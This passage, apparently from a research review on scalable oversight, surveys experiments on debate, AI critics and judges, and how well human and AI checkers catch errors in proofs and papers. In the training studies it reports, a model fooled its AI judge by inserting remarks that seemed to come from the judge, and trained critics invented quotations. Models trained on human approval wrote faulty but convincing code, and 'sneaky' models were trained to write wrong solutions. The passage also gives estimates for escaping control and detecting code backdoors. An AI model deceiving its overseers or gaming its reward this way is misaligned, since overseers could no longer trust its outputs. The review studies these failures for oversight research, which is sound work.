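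People's confidence was informative after a debate but misleading after consultancy. Consultancy raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving their overall accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, those whose confidence was at least 75 were right 74% of the time. This suggests that judges who are allowed to leave a critique unresolved when they are unsure will make fewer mistakes in the rulings they do give.

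Combining judges' answers may help too. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but it did raise their confidence.

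These judges had a harder task in one respect than a judge of mathematical critiques, who can check a named line for a wrong sign. Concorde is a good witness for anyone who can look it up, but these judges could not, so they had to decide which debater to believe. The 58.6% therefore measures how well people choose between two plausible accounts, and it could be far below j, the chance that a judge upholds a valid critique with a checkable witness.

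### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so the researchers ran a second version in which they told each model to hold a general belief about the subject. In half of the cases the belief was false, for instance that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table gives the accuracy of five models before and after debate, with an asterisk marking each statistically significant change. Each figure is based on just under 200 judgements without assigned beliefs and about 400 with them.

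| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |

The study's title, which states that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, is too strong. With assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points, as much as the 324 people did, and GPT-4o gained 7. Claude Sonnet 4's results do fit the title. Debate made it slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was right (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate when the belief was wrong (13.1% to 8.1%). Much smaller models did even worse. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

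The assigned beliefs make the results hard to interpret. The model's instructions were to answer from its assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may have failed to follow the argument, or it may have given more weight to the first instruction.

### A critic who has to find the error

In all the debates described so far in this section, the debaters were assigned sides, and one of them had to oppose the wrong answer. Nobody had to notice an error unprompted, so these experiments do not measure c, the chance that a critic finds an error. They may also make judging too easy, because current models are worse at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. Khan and colleagues saw this in their consultants and attribute it to training on human feedback.

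Elasky and colleagues used a version of debate without assigned sides. One model solves a problem, and a critic (another copy of the same model) reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the critic's case, and rules the solution right or wrong. The purpose is to identify answers worth rewarding when no answer key exists, but the experiments used problems that did have one. These were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule for transforming coloured grids.

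The baseline was open consultancy, in which the solver defends the answer it chose and no critic argues against it. This is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy, which forces the adviser to defend an answer it may know is wrong.

The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". A judge who always gives the same verdict scores at most 0.5, so this measure avoids the problem with GPT-3.5's 95.3% in Marro and colleagues' benchmark.

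The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts where the judge worked through the problem itself instead of only summarising what others said.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (95% interval) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) | 88% | 91% |
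| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right solutions about as often as before.

The Gemini result is the most encouraging for critique-resilience. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, but a critic's help raised its macro-F1 as a judge from 0.77 to 0.91. A judge that cannot find an answer can apparently still judge one well, which is what Marro and colleagues wanted to show with GPT-3.5.

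Readers of the study objected to macro-F1 because it can reward a judge just for disagreeing more often. Suppose half of all solutions are right and two judges guess at random, one approving 50% of solutions and the other 90%. Both are right half the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second only 0.40. The objection is fair, because judges do approve more often in consultancy.

However, it explains little of the result. In the first Qwen pairing, the judge approved 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges who approved solutions at random at those rates would differ by only 0.01, but the observed gain was 0.14. The three pairings that benefited still gained 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points in plain accuracy, and all three intervals exclude zero.

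The gain is smaller when the judge does better without help. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with the larger 122B model, the gain fell from 0.140 to 0.033, because the new judge already did well in consultancy. A simpler prompt for the original judge cut the gain to 0.073 for the same reason. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to separate this cause from the judges' failure to check.

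It is also unclear how much the successful judges relied on their own judgment. Their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own score, as we would expect if they had just repeated the critic's verdict. The high rates of checking are evidence against that explanation, but the experimenters published those rates only for correct verdicts, so judges may have checked sound objections carefully and still accepted bad ones.

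This design comes closest to the procedure of Marro and colleagues, because the critic has to find the error and the judge has to accept it. The overall score therefore reflects the detection rate cj rather than j alone. The solutions were single programs and grids, so the score does not show how many errors the critic would find in an answer many pages long.

Later exchanges between solver and critic made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One round may be enough when critics are trying to be accurate.

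### Critics trained to win

Critics who are rewarded for winning may behave differently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied such critics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right, and the trained model received a reward when the judge approved its answer. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems.

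Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of right answers fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The two-point gain from debate is small, but the experimenters put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%. More importantly, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, so accuracy did not collapse as training went on.

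The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every question, including those with right answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, which shows that a budget can protect right answers as well as save the judge's time. The limit also left less room to explain subtle errors. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training to win overrode those instructions. These results support the worry that training models to win the game of Marro and colleagues would produce far more weak objections.

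Replies mattered more under these conditions than in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the question. A reply adds little when the critic is honest, but it can expose false claims like these. Letting the solver answer the critique made the judge more reliable again, and accuracy came close to the level with the stronger judge.

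In another test, the experimenters used an answer key to reward the critic for telling the truth. As a classifier, the critic learned to sort right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. A critic can therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, which lowers j even when c is high.

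Part of the difficulty comes from the rules, which required the judge to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. As with the false factorisation of the polynomial, finding a mistake in the argument does not settle whether the conclusion is true, so the judge might still have to solve the problem. The judge would not have to do so if asked only whether one particular step is valid.

### Letting the two sides settle the dispute

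In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge's task easier by having the two sides cooperate. They took difficult multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and kept 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers, one of them correct. The models then looked for the point their disagreement depended on. They had up to five rounds, and after each one either model could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model read the exchange and chose an answer.

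Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, ruled on disputes between two pairs of models. Averaged over judges, pairs and benchmarks, the judges' accuracy was:

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy (each model argues separately for its own answer) | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.6% |

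Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average, with a lead of 4.3 points for one pair of models and 21.3 for the other. Across the 12 combinations of judge, pair and benchmark, the difference ranged from −6.8 to +27.5 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in eight combinations, all in favour of cooperation.

The judge contributed little to the better result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models settle on the right answer through discussion. It is also lower than the 64.6% that the judge could have scored by always trusting the better model, without reading any discussion. That would require knowing in advance which model was better, but earlier test results are often a good guide.

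The debate result is more informative about judges. A judge who knows that one of two answers is right can score 50% by tossing a coin, and these judges scored 49.2%. They gained nothing from the arguments beyond learning which two answers were in dispute. Stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate than with cooperation.

Cooperation also means that if both models settle on a wrong answer, the judge has no objection to examine. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and they assume throughout that both sides are honest. The procedure of Marro and colleagues carries some of the same risk because it lets an author accept an answer and lets either side concede during a debate. The experimenters also chose only disputes in which one side was right, which left out cases where both models make the same mistake from the start.

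### How success changes with the gap in ability

Even if debate works with today's models, it may fail when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly debate's success rate falls as this gap grows. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They gave every model separate Elo ratings as a judge and as a debater. On this scale, a judge rated 400 points above the debaters is right 91% of the time.

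On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings stayed roughly level. A more capable debater did not win more often, possibly because its opponent was just as capable. On the fourth set, neither judges' nor debaters' ratings changed much.

They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The gap could be crossed in several steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Four steps that each succeed 85% of the time all succeed only 52% of the time. The best estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the liar in a game of Mafia, 10.0% for spotting a hidden backdoor in code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario. The estimates fall as the gap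 widens.

Debate looks far better than the other three games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At this gap, debate was expected to do barely better than a coin toss.

The estimate is also very uncertain. Each set of questions had only 20 items, and the ratings of the models in the study span 274 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any the experimenters observed. We can conclude that more capable models judged better in this range, but we can't tell how large the gap must be before judging fails.

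In the backdoor game, more capable models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This is some evidence that stronger models don't make subtler errors, but the code was short and the backdoors were often obvious to people, so it may not hold for errors in a long proof.

### Whether weak models can stand in for people

Researchers often use weak models in place of people who supervise a more capable AI, because weak models are cheap, fast and plentiful. Marro and colleagues relied on this substitution when they used results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 to draw conclusions about mathematicians and future models. The experiments above give several reasons to doubt that weak models can stand in for people.

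Models and people are weak judges in different ways. In Carro and colleagues' study, the five models in the table were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, while people were right about half the time. The experimenters had to tell a model to believe something false to make it as ignorant as a person. A debater can supply a fact that a person with a false belief may lack, but a model told to hold that belief may already know the fact and only be pretending.

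People and Claude Sonnet 4 also responded differently to the same kind of persuasion. After consultancy, people's accuracy barely changed and their confidence rose sharply. Claude moved towards the consultant whatever its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was right and rose from 11% to 21% when it was wrong. Averaged over both beliefs, its accuracy went from 51.5% to 48.0%, almost exactly as people's did, but its confidence dropped from 85 to 79. A researcher who had used Claude to predict how people react to a single persuasive adviser would have got the average accuracy right, but would have expected people's confidence to fall when it rose.

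A weak model may also share the critic's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, while people and a far more capable AI could fail together in different ways. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, every judge came from the same family of models as its critic. This might make the critic's arguments easier for the judge to follow, but both might also miss the same errors.

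Because of these differences, a weak model's results as a judge do not show how well people would do. People gained from debates that did not help Claude, and a weak model may succeed where people would fail, particularly when it can work through a program step by step faster than any person could.

Kenton and colleagues note that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. In that case the weak model is the real judge, so an experiment doesn't need to justify using one in place of a person.

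Experiments on models are most useful for suggesting hypotheses about human judges. For example, people, like models, may favour long critiques or repeat a critic's verdict without checking it, and both are easy to test. The accuracy figures for models should not be applied to people until both have judged the same critiques, half of them valid, and made similar mistakes. In mathematics, the closest test so far is Marro and colleagues' comparison on 61 claims, which is too small to establish whether the figures apply to people.

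The choice of people matters too. Carro and colleagues used judges from the general public, who read a few hundred words about an unfamiliar subject and could not look anything up. Marro and colleagues used trained people who could consult any tool. Both j and f probably differ between the two groups, and none of these experiments measured either quantity for trained people ruling on errors in long proofs.

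## Tests with known errors: what readers and critics miss

The experiments on judges mostly tested how well a judge rules after somebody has raised an objection. To measure c, the chance that a critic finds an error, testers need answers whose errors they know. They can plant errors in a sound text, ask experts to annotate flawed answers, or collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake. Each method distorts the estimate slightly. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and admitted mistakes include only those that somebody found.

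### Readers without help

In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses to it and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

Ten years later, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major planted errors. On the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%. Some then received training, but it had little effect. The averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

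These averages may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the rest. A critic likewise needs only one valid critique. But when an answer contains a single error, the critic has to find that one, and reviewers found a typical planted error less than a third of the time.

Proofs are shorter and more exact than medical papers, but inexperienced readers struggle to judge them too. In 2003 Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates whether four short arguments proved a simple theorem about multiples of 3. Their first judgements were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. After the interviewer made them reconsider each argument, they were right 81% of the time. The students mostly looked for faults in individual lines and tended to overlook faults in the structure, such as proving the converse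 of the theorem instead.

In 2012, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. Undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on formulas. Mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, as if checking whether one followed from the other. Still, the mathematicians did not always agree on which proofs were valid.

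Experts' success also depends on whether they can test an answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long answers in several fields, with experts' notes on the errors. One part contains medical exam questions, most of which an AI model had answered wrongly. Individual clinicians rejected only 44% of the flawed answers, although they could search the internet and typically spent about half an hour on a question. Programmers who checked short competition programs rejected 98% of the faulty ones and only 1% of the correct ones. They had to support each rejection with an input on which the program fails, a witness that a judge can check.

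The programmers did much worse on arguments that correctly classified a program as working or faulty but gave bad reasons. Their explanations of what was wrong matched the reference explanation in only 26% of cases, compared with 24% for the best AI model. Some mismatches may be two experts describing different real faults. Still, a right conclusion probably makes readers less suspicious of the argument for it, as it might with the false factorisation of the polynomial.

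### Rejecting an answer and naming its error

Early studies tested whether AI critics could help people find more errors. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries. As Recchia and colleagues recount, people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by a model. Their AI critic caught more of these bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

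Since then, testers have had models check much harder answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that three AI models had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts marked every step as right or wrong and found at least one wrong step in 158 solutions. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours, even though the graders had official solutions and could use any tool. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, but left out proofs that were trivial to judge, so its set is harder than an ordinary sample.

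The table separates three results that a single accuracy score would combine. For the olympiad problems, naming the right error means identifying the first wrong step. In the other tests, it means giving an explanation that matches the experts' notes.

| Checker | Material | Flawed answers rejected | Right error named | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | Medical questions | 44% | 34% | 8% |
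| o3-mini | Medical questions | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Graduate-level science | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| o3-mini | University mathematics and related subjects | 99% | 75% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | Olympiad problems | 94% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Olympiad problems | 59% | 24% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | University proofs | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | University proofs | 38% | 35% | 4% |

Models often reject a flawed answer without finding what is wrong with it. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 148 of the 158 flawed olympiad solutions, but its first marked step was the first actual error in only 107. It may still have found a later error in some of the other 41. On the university proofs, GPT-5.5's explanation did not match the experts' in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

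For critique-resilience, c is closer to the share of errors named than to the share of flawed answers rejected, because a critic has to name a specific fault and a careful judge will reject the critique if that fault is not there. In the earlier example with 100 answers, replacing the critic's 80% with GPT-5.5's 55% lowers the chance that a surviving answer is right from 0.84 to 0.74.

The false-alarm rate also differs from f, the chance that a right answer is rejected, because the judge can still dismiss a false alarm. If a critic objects to 21% of sound proofs and the judge wrongly upholds a quarter of those objections, f is about 5%. To dismiss false alarms, the judge would need to know the subject's conventions. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example when it treated a customary omission or an equivalent formulation as a serious error.

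Models with few false alarms often have few because they accept nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted 41 of the 42 sound olympiad solutions, but also 126 of the 158 flawed ones. A test that reported only false alarms would rank it above GPT-5.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes two common ways in which models overlook an error. They repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, or they fill in a missing justification and approve the proof as if the author had supplied it. One remedy is to have the model repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair is substantial. A set of 12 such specialised prompts found 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt found 108. These numbers make the prompts look better than they are, because the experimenters developed the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and some of the prompts rejected many correct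 proofs.

A checker can catch more errors without raising more false alarms. Kong and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs approved it. On 94 proofs held out from training, this checker rejected 85% of the invalid proofs and 21% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 80% of the invalid proofs and 37% of the valid ones.

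None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so current critics may find more errors.

### Errors in whole papers

Critics usually find fewer errors when they have to read a whole paper. The clearest case is *FLAWS* (2025), which contains 713 examples of a research paper with an inserted error that undermines one of its key claims. Even when allowed to name ten suspicious passages per example, GPT-5 included the inserted error only 39% of the time.

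Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, on natural errors. They gave it the uncorrected versions of 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a named lemma or theorem. After eight attempts at each paper, it had still missed about 40% of the 109 errors. It also flagged several other places per paper. Some of these could be real mistakes that the papers' authors never mentioned, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

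The share of errors found depends heavily on the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Two smaller models trained specifically on peer reviews or on finding errors in papers found almost nothing. Most systems raised few false alarms on clean copies of the papers, and most false alarms were objections to the mathematics.

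Combining different critics catches more errors, but not all of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, whereas running the same model again caught no more errors. If the 11 systems in the published ranking had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that a reader needs.

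Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors. Many of the other 441 may be sound, because the original papers had faults of their own. A judge would have to rule on all of them to find out, so a critic allowed unlimited comments can use up the judge's limited time even if most of the comments are reasonable.

### Reviewing only the flagged errors

To save time, experts often check only what an AI model has flagged as an error. This measures how often the model's flags are right, but not how many errors it missed.

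Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, for a total of 1,395 proofs. An AI judge and a second automated check flagged 29 as wrong. Two of the paper's authors, both trained in mathematics, reviewed all 29 and confirmed 26. About 90% of the flags were therefore right, which is a very good rate for someone who has to decide whether to accept them.

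We know much less about the 1,366 proofs that nobody flagged. The reviewers read 18 of them, all from a group of 371 that took a different route from the human proof, and found no errors. A sample that small is compatible with as many as 55 wrong proofs in the group, more than twice the number confirmed wrong. The reviewers sampled none of the other 995 or so. In 64 cases, the AI judge had accepted a proof because it cited the same definitions and theorems as the human proof, without assessing the reasoning.

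The second check found errors that the AI judge had missed. It looked for contradictory assumptions about the positions of points, lines and circles. Of the 26 confirmed errors, 11 were in proofs that the judge had already passed, so the judge caught at most 15, or 58%. The judge was instructed to pass borderline proofs, which helps to explain why it raised few false alarms.

Li and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the automated checks flagged none of the models' 930 proofs. These stronger models probably made fewer mistakes, but the checks miss two errors in five, so the result does not show that the models made no mistakes.

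*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both false alarms and missed mistakes for an AI checker of published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. When they planted 90 mistakes, it found 60%. If it finds natural mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contain about 440, and reviewing only what it flagged would leave about 175 undiscovered.

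### What a judge has to look at

Some errors are hard for a critic to find but easy for a judge to confirm once the critic has pointed them out. The table lists six kinds of error, roughly from easiest to hardest to confirm.

| Error | What the critic can show | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algebra | A value at which the two sides differ | A short calculation |
| Missing case | An example that none of the cases covers | The list of cases |
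| Misapplied theorem | A condition of the theorem that does not hold | The exact statement of the theorem |
| False citation | The passage that contradicts the claim | The cited source |
| Wrong reading of the question | The question next to the statement proved | Knowledge of what the question means |
| Flaw spread across many steps | Claims that cannot all be true | Sometimes most of the argument |

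**Wrong algebra** is well suited to both critics and judges, because a computer can check it. In the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors without tools and 91% with the same instructions and the ability to run code. Its detection of mathematical errors rose from 55% to 71%.

**A missing case** is much easier to confirm than to notice. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution that had to cover every real number α that is not an even integer. It covered numbers that are an odd integer plus at least 2/3, but missed numbers that are an even integer plus a small fraction. An AI checker approved the step. A critic could refute it with α = 2.1, and the judge would only have to check that 2.1 fits none of the cases.

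A critic can give no such example for an omission in an empirical paper, like the seven that every system in Litvak's test missed. The critic can only say that the paper never mentions something, such as whether the researchers reported all their measurements. A reply from the author helps here, because the author can refute a false accusation by quoting the passage that mentions it. If the author has nothing to quote, the judge can uphold the critique without reading the whole paper.

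**A misapplied theorem** is easy to confirm if the judge knows the theorem or can look it up. A false statement that sounds like standard knowledge is harder to catch. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary AI check caught the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed contained false mathematics that looked rigorous, in areas the model did not know well.

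**A false citation** looks like a true one until somebody opens the source. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer that must retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims. It found 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning, several models did as well as this reviewer without being required to look anything up, perhaps because they already knew the literature.

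**Misreading the question** is a common way for strong models to fail, and it can leave every line of a proof correct. Kong and colleagues classified 41 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs as errors of strategy, which include misreading the problem and setting out to prove the wrong thing. A critic can misread the question too. All three false accusations in the Euclid study concerned two propositions about square numbers. The AI judge wrongly required the new proofs to cover cubes as well, because the human proof does. Barkallah and colleagues guard against such errors with a separate check that compares the statement proved with the statement posed, before anyone looks at the argument.

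**A flaw spread across many steps** is the hardest to judge from an excerpt, though sometimes only two places matter. Barkallah and colleagues give the example of an olympiad solution that proves a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second, so a judge who sees the two claims together can quickly confirm the error.

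The geometric errors that the second check found in the Euclid proofs were harder to spot. Each step looked sound, but together the steps assumed an impossible arrangement of points or lines. A critic can still make such an error checkable by listing the assumptions that conflict. If nobody can find the conflicting assumptions, the argument is what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated, and even a judge who never makes mistakes has no specific objection to rule on.

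GPT-5.5's misses on the university proofs fit this order only partly. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and miscalculations. Another 25 had structural faults, such as incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps, and only one had a misapplied theorem or an unsupported assumption. But Kong and colleagues do not report how many invalid proofs of each kind the model saw, so we cannot calculate how likely it was to miss each kind.

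### Answers made to convince and answers made to be checked

The chance of catching an error also depends on how the answer is written. In 2024 Wen and colleagues trained language models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. People approved more of the answers after the models were trained, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 18 points on programming. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

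Kenton and colleagues later saw a similar effect with an AI judge when they trained a model without a critic. Capable models may also produce errors that are harder to notice even when they haven't been trained to persuade. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, checkers most easily caught the wrong steps of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models whose work they checked, and had the most trouble with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

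Training can also make answers easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, again in 2024, trained two models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept. The "helpful" model was trained to write correct solutions and the "sneaky" model to write wrong ones, while the smaller model was trained to tell them apart. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately, but found the sneaky model's solutions harder to judge. The helpful model's solutions were easier to check but less often correct than those of a model trained only for correct answers. The problems were also far easier than those for which a judge would need critique-resilience.

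Barkallah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite finished proofs as short modules, each of which states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, taking the results of the earlier modules as given. In the olympiad example, the rewrite put the claim about d and −d next to the lemma that misused it, and the model found the error.

They tested the method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, in which referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the original proofs and 66% when it checked the modules. This gain is encouraging but amounts to only about three errors. About the same share of its objections matched a referee's in both cases (76% and 77%). On the 100 research papers, checking the modules also found more errors than reading the originals, and it flagged fewer places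 that matched no known error.

The rewriting can introduce mistakes or silently correct existing ones, so the modules may not contain the author's original argument. Lean translations have the same weakness. Barkallah and colleagues let the model compare the two versions and fix the differences, but this comparison can fail too. They suggest training models to write in modules from the start, so that no translation is needed.

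AI models do not seem to write for human checkers by default. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs of Euclid's propositions averaged 568 words, compared with 314 for the human proofs. About 40% of the citations in Claude's proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs, because the model often rebuilt an argument from the basics where a person would have cited an earlier theorem. GPT-6 Astra had the same habit, and telling it to prefer established theorems changed almost nothing. A reader of such a proof needs to know fewer theorems but has more steps to check. Li and colleagues did not test which version people check more accurately, and Barkallah and colleagues tested their modules only on AI checkers.

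## How far experts agree that something is an error

A judge can rule correctly on a critique only if there is a correct ruling. Nobody disputes the result of substituting x = 0 into a false factorisation, but many objections to a proof are less clear. Two competent people can disagree about whether a step needs more justification or whether a theorem applies. Several teams have had experts grade the same answers independently. The experts mostly agree on whether an answer is right, but much less on what is wrong with it.

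### Graders of research-level proofs

For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected research-level questions from mathematicians. The mathematicians then graded AI models' answers to their own questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. To test the grading, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders.

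Each grader scored an answer from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and marked whether it had certain faults and merits. Two graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was incorrect. Agreement was 70.4% on calculation errors, 74.0% on conceptual errors and 74.4% on invented facts. The graders gave the same overall score 56.2% of the time and came within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

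Some of this agreement is due to chance. People who picked scores at random would come within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. In the benchmark's main results, graders marked invented facts in well under 20% of answers. Two people who each mark a random 15% of answers will agree on 74.5% of them, mostly because neither marked anything. The 74.4% agreement on invented facts may therefore be no better than chance, unless invented facts were more common in the answers used for this test.

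On the other hand, the graders had to find the errors themselves, so they could disagree without having different standards. Suppose an answer has a logical error and each grader has an independent 80% chance of noticing it. They will give the same verdict only 68% of the time, even if both would accept the error once someone pointed it out. The 66.7% therefore depends on both c, the chance of finding an error, and j, the chance of recognising one. To separate them, an experimenter would have to show both graders the same alleged error and ask each whether it is one.

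When Schmitt and colleagues looked at the disagreements, they found that the second grader had sometimes rejected an answer because the grader did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. The researchers expect question authors to make this mistake less often. A debate could also help, because the answer's author can reply with the reference and the judge can look it up.

### Agreement beyond chance

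Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics. Five AI models each wrote proofs for 11 graph theory problems, first from the plain question and then with an instruction to reason step by step. All three people graded both sets of 55 proofs with a reference solution beside them.

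| Graders | Kappa, plain question | Kappa, step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
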